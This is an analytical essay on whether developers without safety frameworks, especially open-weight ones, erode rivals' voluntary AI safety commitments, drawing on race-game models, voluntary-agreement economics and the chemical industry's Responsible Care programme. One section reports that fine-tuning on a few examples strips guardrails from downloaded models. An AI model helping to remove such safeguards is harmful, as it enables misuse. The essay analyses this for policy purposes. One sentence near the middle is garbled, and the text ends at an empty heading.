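# How smaller and open-weight AI developers can undercut voluntary safety commitments

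## Whom voluntary commitments bind, and how rivals can undercut them

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish voluntary safety frameworks, which set out how they will test a model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what they will do if the tests find such a risk. No law required the first companies to write a framework, and a company can rewrite its own. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had a framework by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Governments brokered shorter joint pledges in 2023, 2024 and 2026.

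Many developers have no safety framework, and maintaining one takes money and time. Developers without one could therefore win business from companies that have one, and those companies may then relax their frameworks to keep up.

### What a framework contains and what it costs

Under most frameworks, a company names a level of capability at which a model would become dangerous, tests new models against that level, and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as refusals trained into the model, filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and restricted access. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science education make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models past that threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers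 (smaller programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of the other precautions.

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison cover safeguards at release and some kind of oversight. Eleven cover the security of weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that this standard is severe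 for so young a field, and they scored what companies had written rather than what companies did. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for big steps like pausing development. A company can therefore often give way to a rival without breaking its word, and a study that counts only broken promises will miss those cases.

Delay is the most visible disadvantage of keeping a safety commitment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, notes that a developer who holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Safety filters also take computing power every time someone uses the model. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about viruses will block some harmless ones, and the people who asked those may switch to another model. Reducing a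 dangerous ability can also make a model less useful, since the coding skill that customers pay for also helps someone who wants to break into a network. Finally, the developer has to pay the people who design the tests, try to get past the filters and read the alerts.

In the post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described the cost of its present biological and chemical safeguards as "reasonable", but published no figures with that judgement. It added that some of the measures it had foreseen for more capable models might prove impossible for one company alone, such as a standard of weight security meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Estimates of how much a rival saves by doing without such safeguards are, for now, largely guesswork.

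### Why companies adopt one anyway

Anthropic says it wanted a rule that would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launch. It also hoped that other companies would copy the idea, in a "race to the top", and that their versions would later inform legislation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But the claim that Anthropic influenced them is Anthropic's own, and the order of events doesn't show why they adopted them.

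Outside pressure also matters. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public ratings, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Investors can use a framework to judge a company's exposure to risk. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a similar interest, since they may inherit its liabilities.

Some companies may also hope to prevent a law, because a believable promise to police themselves weakens the case for one. After the White House pledge of September 2026, KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* described start-up founders and investors delighted with the government's hands-off stance, while David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the pledge "no substitute for hard law". Outsiders have a hard time telling a company that wants to shape legislation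 from one that wants to avoid it, because both publish a framework.

Most of these outside motives depend on reputational exposure, meaning how much a firm stands to lose if someone discovers and publicises careless conduct. A company with a famous name, large corporate customers and staff who could easily find other jobs has a lot to lose. A company that few people have heard of has less to lose, and so less reason to sign. Voluntary schemes tend not to attract the members whose behaviour most needs to change, a problem economists call adverse selection.

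There is some sign of adverse selection in which companies have followed through. Twenty companies accepted the 2024 Seoul summit pledge to publish a safety framework. At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of them as having published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba appear nowhere on METR's list. This pattern is consistent with adverse selection but doesn't prove it, because a company whose models are well short of dangerous also has less to write a framework about.

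Voluntary commitments are also becoming less voluntary. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, and developers can use a framework to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions the possibility that the US Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break even purely public promises. However, companies still choose much of what they promise, so a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising little.

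### What changes when anyone can download the model

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or an approved host, so every request goes to a computer that the developer or its partner controls. Filters can screen requests there, and staff can spot a pattern of abuse and close the account. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the developer can fix them for every user at once.

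An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot recall. Many people call these models "open source", but strictly that would mean publishing the training data and code too. Open-weight models let users keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to a language or trade the developer never thought of, and often pay less.

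Most safeguards stop being enforceable once a model is downloaded, because filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers. Trained refusals remain in the downloaded weights, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, a further and much smaller round of training on chosen examples. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which fewer than a hundred examples reversed "unlearning", a technique for suppressing dangerous knowledge. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, counted thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that had been modified to remove their guardrails. They report that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss had appeared since OpenAI released it with open weights in August 2025. A licence may forbid such changes, but the developer can't see what users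 do on their own computers. Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect copies that people already have.

Open-weight developers can still reduce the risk, but they have to do nearly all of the work before release because they can't correct mistakes afterwards. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data leaves less for anyone to unlock later. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this resisted hostile fine-tuning about ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. Before deciding to publish gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how bad the result would be.

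How much this matters depends on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones on a given measure. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it at under a year on prominent benchmarks. For cyber skills, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute, and *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Tom's Hardware) reports a September estimate of just over four months from Mozilla. These estimates don't all measure the same thing, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but all three suggest that the lag is short. A follower can shorten it through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which can spare the follower part of the leader's research.

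### Undercutting, free-riding and shared danger

People who say that careless developers "undercut" careful ones may mean several different things, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, finish equally capable models in the same week. Under its safety framework, Alder spends two months testing its model, finds that it could help someone grow a dangerous virus, and adds a filter that blocks such help along with a fair number of innocent questions. Birch has no framework and releases its model immediately, without a filter.

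A vaccine laboratory gets tired of waiting for Alder, then of its refusals, and moves its subscription to Birch. This is undercutting in the proper sense, because Birch gains users or speed over a committed firm by skipping precautions that the committed firm takes.

Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee reads Alder's test results, concludes that the industry is regulating itself, and drops a bill that would have required both firms to run tests. Birch is free-riding, which means it benefits from another firm's restraint without exercising any itself. Birch can also damage the reputation it shares with Alder, since a scandal over Birch's model may frighten off Alder's customers.

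Suppose one developer, Alder, filters out dangerous questions, and a rival, Birch, does not. Someone Alder's filter turns away can ask Birch the same question and get an answer, so Alder has paid for a filter that makes the public hardly any safer. In this problem of shared danger, a rival's release raises the risk that everyone faces, so one firm's caution achieves less.

Any of these can happen without the others. If Birch's only users were hobbyists who would never have paid Alder, Alder would lose no revenue, but the man would still get his answer. If Birch's model were much weaker and much cheaper, it might take many customers while adding very little danger. Each also requires different evidence. Undercutting should show up in sales, usage and release dates, while free-riding should show up in what customers and legislators believe about the industry. Establishing shared danger requires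 working out what a malicious user could have done without the release.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

The distinction also matters for judging a company that loosens its rules. Undercutting gives it a commercial reason to do so, while shared danger gives it a reason that even a firm indifferent to profit might accept. Anthropic gives the second reason in its policy, saying that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. Some developers have prepared for it with an adjustment clause, which lets them lower their safeguards if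 a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards. A company's own explanation can't settle which reason moved it, because the public-spirited reason also sounds better in public.

The theoretical case for undercutting is easy to make. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), for instance, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) 

being a comparison of existing arrangements for AI governance, treats safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut and expects commitments to erode over time as a result. That is an inference from incentives, and actual cases are harder to read. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for further safety tests. Within weeks of the eventual release, Özcan and colleagues write, DeepSeek and Alibaba brought out open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI plainly bore a cost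 that the other two did not visibly bear. Yet they may have tested in private, and nothing in the episode shows that OpenAI lost users because of the delay. Customers also choose open-weight models for their price and for the control they offer, as both Hedlin and Tom's Hardware point out. A rival that wins on those grounds has beaten the committed firm without undercutting its safety rules.

### Size, visibility and openness

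In these arguments, the developer that undercuts commitments is typically small, obscure and publishes its weights. These three properties have different effects. A firm's size determines whether it can afford thorough tests and how many customers it can serve from its own computers. Its visibility determines how much its reputation is at risk. Openness determines whether safeguards still work after release, and it is a property of a release rather than a company. OpenAI, for example, sells closed models but has also published the weights of gpt-oss, and Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* counts Google's Gemma models as open-weight.

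A small closed developer may escape public notice, and the fixed cost of testing is a heavier burden for it than for a large company. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. Small closed firms sometimes make voluntary commitments anyway. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is one of the twelve companies with a safety framework. If a small closed firm's model turns out to be dangerous, the firm can add a filter the next day, close accounts or withdraw the model.

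A small open-weight developer has no such remedy. Other companies can host its model and anyone can copy it, so its reach doesn't depend on its own servers, and the copies will survive if the developer goes bankrupt. It can therefore add far more to the shared danger than its revenue would suggest.

Large open-weight developers, such as Alibaba with its Qwen models or Meta with Llama, can afford safety tests, so lack of money doesn't explain a missing evaluation. They are also well known, but the effect of public attention depends on whose opinion matters to them. A Chinese company may care a great deal about its standing with customers and officials at home but less about its standing in Washington. Smaller developers can become well known too. DeepSeek was little known outside the field until January 2025, when it released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of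 benchmarks, so the weights were already public by the time the company drew wide attention.

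## Economic models of a safety pledge that only some firms keep

Economists modelled voluntary agreements among polluting firms long before any company wrote an AI safety framework, and other researchers have since built similar models of AI developers. Researchers use these models to work out when one firm's carelessness gives another a reason to be careless too. The figures are hypothetical, so the models can't be used to measure how much business careless developers have taken from careful ones.

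### The race game

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine two developers racing for supremacy in some field of AI. In every round each developer plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs an amount c. Unsafe play costs nothing and is s times as fast, because the developer skips precautions that take time. The market yields a benefit b each round, and the two developers divide it in proportion to their speed. What a firm earns in one round therefore depends on both choices:

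| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays safe | b/2 − c | b/(s+1) − c |
| Firm plays unsafe | sb/(s+1) | b/2 |

Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1 and, in most of their examples, s at 1.5. Against a safe rival, a safe firm then earns 1 and an unsafe firm earns 2.4. Against an unsafe rival, a safe firm earns 0.6 and an unsafe firm earns 2. A firm therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, and two unsafe firms each earn more than two safe ones, so nothing in the game so far would make a profit-seeking firm play safe.

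The chance of discovery changes that. If someone finds out that a firm has been playing unsafe, customers avoid its product and it earns nothing that round, while a safe rival takes the whole market. When both firms play unsafe, a firm has to escape discovery to earn anything, and it takes all of b if its rival doesn't escape too. Let p stand for the firm's own chance of discovery and q for its rival's:

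| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm plays safe | b/2 − c | (1 − q)b/(s+1) + qb − c |
| Firm plays unsafe | (1 − p)sb/(s+1) | (1 − p)[(1 − q)b/2 + qb] |

In the original version p and q are the same number, and the last entry shrinks to (1 − p²)b/2.

### A famous firm and an obscure rival

Journalists and researchers watch some AI companies far more closely than others, so a single chance of discovery for every firm fits the industry poorly. An illustration based on the model can instead give each firm its own chance. It keeps the values above and assumes that discovering one firm doesn't affect the chance of discovering the other. It leaves out the full model's prize for winning the race and the risk of a disaster along the way.

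If the rival plays safe, safe play earns the firm 1, and unsafe play earns it 2.4 times its chance of escaping discovery. The two payoffs are equal when the chance of escape is about 0.417, so the firm plays safe only if its chance of discovery exceeds about 0.583.

Now suppose the rival is an obscure developer that plays unsafe, with a 0.1 chance of discovery. If the firm stays safe, it usually gets the smaller share of the market and occasionally all of it, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 0.84. If it also drops its precautions, its expected payoff is 2.2 times its chance of escaping discovery. The firm's own chance of discovery must now exceed 0.618, a higher threshold than before, for staying safe to earn more.

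| Firm's chance of discovery | Safe, against safe rival | Unsafe, against safe rival | Safe, against obscure unsafe rival | Unsafe, against obscure unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.84 | 1.98 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

A firm at 0.60 keeps its pledge as long as its rival plays safe, because it earns 1 by staying safe and 0.96 by defecting. Once the obscure rival defects, the firm earns 0.88 by defecting too and only 0.84 by staying safe, so it defects. A firm at 0.70 keeps its pledge in both cases, but the rival's defection cuts its income from 1 to 0.84, a loss of about a sixth that someone who read only its safety policy would never notice. A firm at 0.10 plays unsafe whatever its rival does.

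The obscure rival can make a firm abandon its safety pledge only if the firm's own chance of being caught is between 0.583 and 0.618, a narrow range. If the rival could never be caught, the upper limit would rise to 0.70. If the rival's chance of being caught rose above about 0.15, the range would disappear, because the rival would lose its customers to the safe firm often enough to make safety more attractive than before. So in this model, undercutting erodes commitments only if the careless rival is almost never caught and the committed firm was already close to abandoning its pledge.

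More competitors make a commitment harder to keep. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the game for larger groups, in which each safe firm counts as one share of the market and each unsafe firm as s shares. If three firms divide the same benefit of 4 and all play safe, each earns 0.33, because its market share shrinks while the cost of safety stays at 1. A firm that cheats on two safe rivals earns 1.71 if it isn't caught. Staying safe is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 0.81, compared with 0.58 when the firm had one rival. The effect would be weaker if the market grew with the number of firms, but its direction matches the simulations by Han and colleagues, in which larger groups were more likely to contain at least one unsafe player who then won the race.

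### The prize for finishing first

In the full game, the winner also collects a large prize B after W rounds of development, or shares it in a tie. A firm that plays unsafe throughout has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Han and colleagues simulated a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more, to see which behaviour spread.

When the prize is close and far larger than the income from any one round, the outcome depends mostly on speed. Two unsafe firms reach the prize s times sooner than two safe ones but may lose it to a setback, which has probability p_r. The pair does better by playing safe if p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 when s is 1.5. However, a single unsafe firm beats a safe one to the entire prize, so safe play spreads only when p_r exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78 for the same s. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe play spreads even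 though all firms would earn more by playing safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

When p_r is below 0.33, the paper describes unsafe play as best for everyone and warns that regulation would do harm. But "everyone" includes only the players, because the model measures welfare as their average payoff. In the main calculation, only the careless firm suffers the setback, and in an extension the racers share it. Neither covers an AI model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon, where the victims aren't in the race and the developer might lose little. In that case, a low p_r would mean only that the danger falls on people outside the race.

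In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) point out that starting safe and then copying a rival's previous move doesn't protect a firm in a short race, though this strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games. One safe round against an unsafe rival puts the firm behind, and matching the rival's speed afterwards only stops the gap from growing. Safe play and copying do much better when the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about each round's income. An adjustment clause in a safety framework resembles the copying strategy, so the model suggests that in a short race such a clause would neither deter the rival nor win back the lead.

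*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people play. Volunteers recruited online played a two-person version of the race in which they could see both players' previous moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The maximum risk of a setback was 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group. Pham and colleagues report no clear difference between the 0.6 and 0.9 groups, the comparison planned in advance. Exploratory analyses linked unsafe choices to the opponent's last move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first choice.

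This fits the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. But the researchers looked for the pattern only after their planned test had found nothing clear, and the participants had no customers, staff or regulators. Participants could also see exactly what their opponent had done, which real developers often can't.

### A pledge with penalties for cheats

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge to the game. Before the race, two developers can agree to play safe in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that declines may play unsafe without penalty. If a developer signs and then plays unsafe, either its partner or an outside institution can punish it by slowing its development.

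The simulated population contains honest signatories who punish cheats, honest signatories who leave the punishing to others, cheats who sign but play unsafe, developers who openly refuse to sign, and developers who play safe without signing. When the risk of a setback is low, the open refusers come to dominate. At intermediate risk, in the lower part of the dilemma zone, the signatories who punish cheats do best. At high risk, developers play safe even without an agreement. By the model's definitions, voluntary pledges therefore produce desirable behaviour at every level of risk, whereas punishing all unsafe play would also suppress beneficial risk-taking.

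The result depends on the penalties. Without them, a pledge would mostly help cheats find careful firms to exploit, because a developer does best by signing, letting its partner play safe, and then playing unsafe itself. At the usual values, the cheat would collect 2.4 each round to its partner's 0.6, and would also take the final prize.

The punishment also must not slow the punisher too much. In one set of simulations, it reduces the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing reduces the punisher's own speed from 1 to 0.7, the punisher stays ahead. If the punisher's speed instead falls to 0, Han and colleagues find that cheats can survive in the population.

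Firms that refuse the pledge escape punishment, but in the main version of the model, retaliation keeps them in check. Signatories play safe with each other and unsafe against everyone else, so a firm that refuses gives up its chance of a safe opponent. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant where players stay safe even without an agreement, although their explanation of the main result relies on retaliation.

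AI safety frameworks differ from this pledge in two ways. A company adopts its framework alone, whereas the pledge lapses unless its competitor also signs. And although California can fine large developers for violating their frameworks, competitors have no agreed way to slow down a company that breaks its word. In 2020, Han and colleagues suggested punishing an offender by reporting its misconduct to the authorities and the media and by refusing to collaborate with it. In 2021, they proposed damaging its public reputation. Such penalties would hurt a famous company much more than an obscure one, and under the pledge's rules, an obscure company that never signed would face none of them.

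### Why some firms take part and others stay out

In the race game, a non-signatory gains because its rival is slower. Environmental economists have studied a different benefit. When some firms cut pollution, the whole industry may avoid a tax or a law.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, start with two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The government wants to cut total emissions from 20 to 16, and will impose a tax of 4 per unit emitted unless the factories make the cut voluntarily. Under the tax, each factory would cut its emissions to 8 and earn 64 after tax. If both join a voluntary agreement, each also cuts to 8 but pays no tax, and earns 96. If only one joins, it has to make the whole cut alone and earns 84, while the other changes nothing and earns 100.

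Each factory would prefer that the other do the work. But if one stays out, the other still earns more by participating (84) than it would under the tax (64). So one will probably participate while the other free-rides, even though the participant earns less and can see this happening.

The same figures can be applied to ten factories that have to cut their total from 100 units to 80. If four take part, each cuts 5 units and earns 75. If one of them left, the other three would each have to cut 6.7 units and would earn less than the 64 that every factory earns under the tax. The agreement would collapse and the tax would take effect, so the fourth member stays. A fifth factory would earn 84 by joining, but it earns 100 by staying out. Dawson and Segerson call an agreement self-enforcing if its members do at least as well as under the tax, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by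 joining. They prove that the only self-enforcing agreement that meets the target is the smallest one its members find worthwhile, so some firms will free-ride unless that agreement requires the entire industry.

This example has a second stable outcome, in which no factory takes part. Each factory emits only 10 units, so none can remove 20 alone and none has a reason to go first. Dawson and Segerson think firms would probably settle on the outcome with an agreement, because all of them do at least as well there, but their proof doesn't cover how the first four would coordinate.

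Two lessons carry over to AI. First, a company may sensibly keep a costly commitment out of self-interest, even while others profit from it, if it believes that the arrangement would otherwise fail and that the alternative would be worse. Second, the alternative has to be credible. Without the threatened tax, factories in the model would have no reason to cut their emissions. Similarly, companies that kept safety commitments mainly to head off legislation would have less reason to do so under a government that had made clear it didn't want such laws.

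The finding that the target can always be met despite free-riders applies less well to safeguards against misuse. Emissions add up, so one factory can compensate for another by cutting more. A developer can't compensate for a rival's missing filter, because people can still misuse the rival's model. Free-riding can therefore leave the danger almost unchanged, rather than just making it more expensive to reduce, as with pollution. The model fits the politics of voluntary commitments better, since a legislature may well be satisfied when a few large companies make them.

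Dawson and Segerson also assume that all firms are identical, so their model can't be used to predict which ones will stay out. They cite a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that found a good deal of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms when a trade association made the agreement. Records from the chemical industry's own safety programme give more detail about who joins. Someone must also check that members keep their promises, and McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that earlier theory had largely ignored the cost of this. A careful AI developer might therefore pay both for its own safeguards and for an inspection system that doesn't cover rivals outside the agreement.

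### When one firm's duty lets another relax

For many AI products, a general developer builds a model and a specialist firm adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. In the simplest version of their economic model, the general developer sets an initial level of safety, the specialist can raise it further, and the two share revenue that grows with the final level. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

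Suppose each of two firms earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, each contributes 0.5, because any more would cost the firm more than it brings in. The product reaches a safety level of 1, and each firm makes a profit of 0.75.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9, which is lower than the product's current level. The general developer can then stop contributing, knowing that the specialist has to reach 0.9 by itself. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit of 0.09. The general developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and the product becomes less safe than it was without the rule.

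If the regulator instead demands 0.6 from the general developer and 1.2 in the finished product, each firm contributes 0.6 and makes 0.84. Both would have preferred this arrangement from the start, but each would have been tempted to contribute a little less and let the other carry the cost. The regulation binds them to a commitment they couldn't make on their own. This example splits revenue equally, whereas Laufer and colleagues also let the firms bargain over the split. They find the backfiring effect under a wide range of conditions.

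In this economic model, the developer of an open-weight AI model corresponds to the general developer, and the companies that host or adapt it correspond to the specialist. If customers or the law expect only those companies to supply safeguards, the developer may leave the work to them. Users who run the weights on their own machines would then get the AI model without safeguards from either. The economic model doesn't show that a careless competitor makes a careful one relax, because its two firms work on the same product and aren't rivals.

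Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. The model has one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its technology and bear the losses from any accident it causes. For instance, a travel agency's chatbot might damage the agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In this model, requiring the businesses to meet a minimum level of safety doesn't make the provider invest less in safety.

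Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The order of events also differs. Tsoy's provider invests in safety before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge for work that saves its customers money, whereas Laufer's firms agree on how to divide the revenue before either has done any work. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on the contracts between AI developers and their customers.

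### Customers who want safety

Tsoy's model contains the best economic reply to the race game, in which safety is always a cost. A business that pays for accidents will pay more for an AI model that causes fewer of them, so the provider can profit from safety even if accidents don't damage its own reputation. Businesses also generally invest more in safety when they compete than they would if they coordinated to maximise the whole industry's profit. The provider may still invest too little, because it captures only part of what its customers gain.

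Suppose we change the race game so that customers pay a safe firm a premium worth 1.4 each round. Against a safe rival, the firm then earns 2.4, the same as an unsafe firm that is certain to escape discovery. Against the obscure unsafe rival, it earns 2.24, slightly more than the 2.2 it could get by cheating with no risk at all. With a premium of that size, the firm keeps its pledge even if nobody is checking.

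Customers have more reason to pay for safety when the danger threatens them. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has good reason to want one that doesn't invent interest rates or insult people. It has much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger elsewhere from getting help with a virus, because the bank bears almost none of that danger and its staff may have to put up with the filter's mistaken refusals. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks, which safety frameworks mainly address, out of the analysis. Customers might care about these risks indirectly, if they feared legal liability or didn't want to be linked to a supplier in a scandal, but that motive again depends on someone noticing.

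Tsoy's main model also has only one provider, so customers can't leave for a cheaper competitor, and Tsoy leaves open-weight models for future work. Customer demand is a good reason to doubt that every safety measure loses money, but it is a weaker argument about the safeguards that a careless rival is most likely to leave out.

Even where safety is costly, c and s combine expenses that a company could separate. If safe play were slower but cost no money, a firm facing one safe rival would stay safe as long as the chance of its cheating being discovered was at least 0.17. If safe play cost 1 but caused no delay, that chance would have to be at least 0.5. At these values, the direct expense gives the firm more reason to cheat than the delay does, so making tests or filters cheaper could protect a commitment better than making them quicker. The game also does not distinguish between filtering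 a model and withholding it, although withholding delays harmless users along with dangerous ones.

### What discovery depends on

The other doubtful assumption is that discovery is random, with a fixed probability that the firm can't affect. In practice, people choose which firms to investigate, and a firm influences how much they can find. A developer that publishes a safety framework tells outsiders what to check. Those who rate published frameworks, for example, have nothing to score at a firm that never wrote one.

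This affects the decision to join as well as the decision to cheat. The obscure developer in the earlier example earns 2.16 against a safe rival. If signing a pledge drew enough attention to raise its chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.6, its best choice would be to play safe, which would earn it only 1. It therefore has a strong reason not to sign, because the pledge would change its behavior. A company already under close scrutiny gives up much less by signing. This difference in exposure is enough to cause adverse selection, even if all the firms care equally about safety.

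In most of these models, each firm also competes with all the others on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the players of the race game in networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play became less common under almost all conditions, but little changed when they gave every player the same number of competitors. They conclude that a regulator might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected firms.

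That is encouraging for commitments that only the largest companies keep, because it suggests that inequality among firms needn't make carelessness spread. But Cimpeanu and colleagues varied how many competitors a firm had, and gave every firm the same chance of being caught if it was careless. They didn't test the case that matters most for undercutting, where a prominent firm gets close scrutiny and fringe developers get almost none.

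An unsafe open-weight model may be easier to expose than an unsafe closed one, even if its developer is obscure, because anyone can download it and test whether it refuses dangerous requests. The developer's loss of income then depends on how many customers leave. In the race game, all of them leave for one round. (Han and colleagues also considered longer boycotts and found that these work like a higher chance of discovery.) Real customers who chose a model for its price, or because they can run it on their own machines, may stay. Suppose an unsafe developer has a 0.9 chance of discovery but loses only a tenth of its income when caught. It would expect to earn 2.18 against a safe rival, slightly more than the obscure developer's 2.16, so it can have very little reason to stop even if its carelessness is well known.

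## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is a set of safety and environmental codes that the chemical industry's main trade association adopted in 1989. For more than a decade, the association required no outside checks and, in practice, punished nobody. Few other voluntary schemes have such good records of what members did after promising to improve, because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency every year since 1987. Researchers have used those reports to test the programme.

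### A shared reputation

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident hurt Union Carbide financially, and *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) notes that shares of other chemical firms, which had nothing to do with the leak, also lost value.

Favourable public opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. A company could therefore spend heavily on safety and still have its reputation damaged by a competitor's accident. The paper compares the industry's reputation to a common fishing ground, which no user can protect alone because any other can spoil it.

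Not every dangerous industry has this problem. Nash notes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that drug companies also make chemicals, and that a 1998 study estimated that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States. But patients feel the benefit of a medicine themselves, whereas most chemicals go to other manufacturers, and the public hears about them mainly when something goes wrong. The drug industry had no plans for a code, while the oil industry launched one in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spill.

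The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than a hundred management practices. The practices mostly prescribed activities rather than results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox remark that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

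Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled any.

### The companies that joined

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same line of business. To measure how well known a firm was, they asked business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

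Large, well-known firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as expected, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to come from dirtier branches of the industry and to pollute more than comparable firms in the same branch.

The second finding is that many careless firms joined, although the usual worry about voluntary schemes is that such firms will stay out. Economists call this adverse selection too, because a scheme that can't screen its members attracts those with the most to hide. A polluter could cite its membership in court or after an accident as evidence that it followed accepted practice. Membership may also have reduced scrutiny from regulators. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members' plants received fewer planned inspections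 than other plants, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower.

King and Lenox concede that firms in the programme may simply have reported their emissions more fully, and so looked dirtier than firms that kept sloppy records.

Some firms did stay out of the programme and still benefit from it. According to Lenox, these free riders tended to be small or to do little business in chemicals, and their absence probably didn't trouble the public much. A few clean firms may also have stayed out because they feared joining would damage their reputation.

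### What happened to members' pollution

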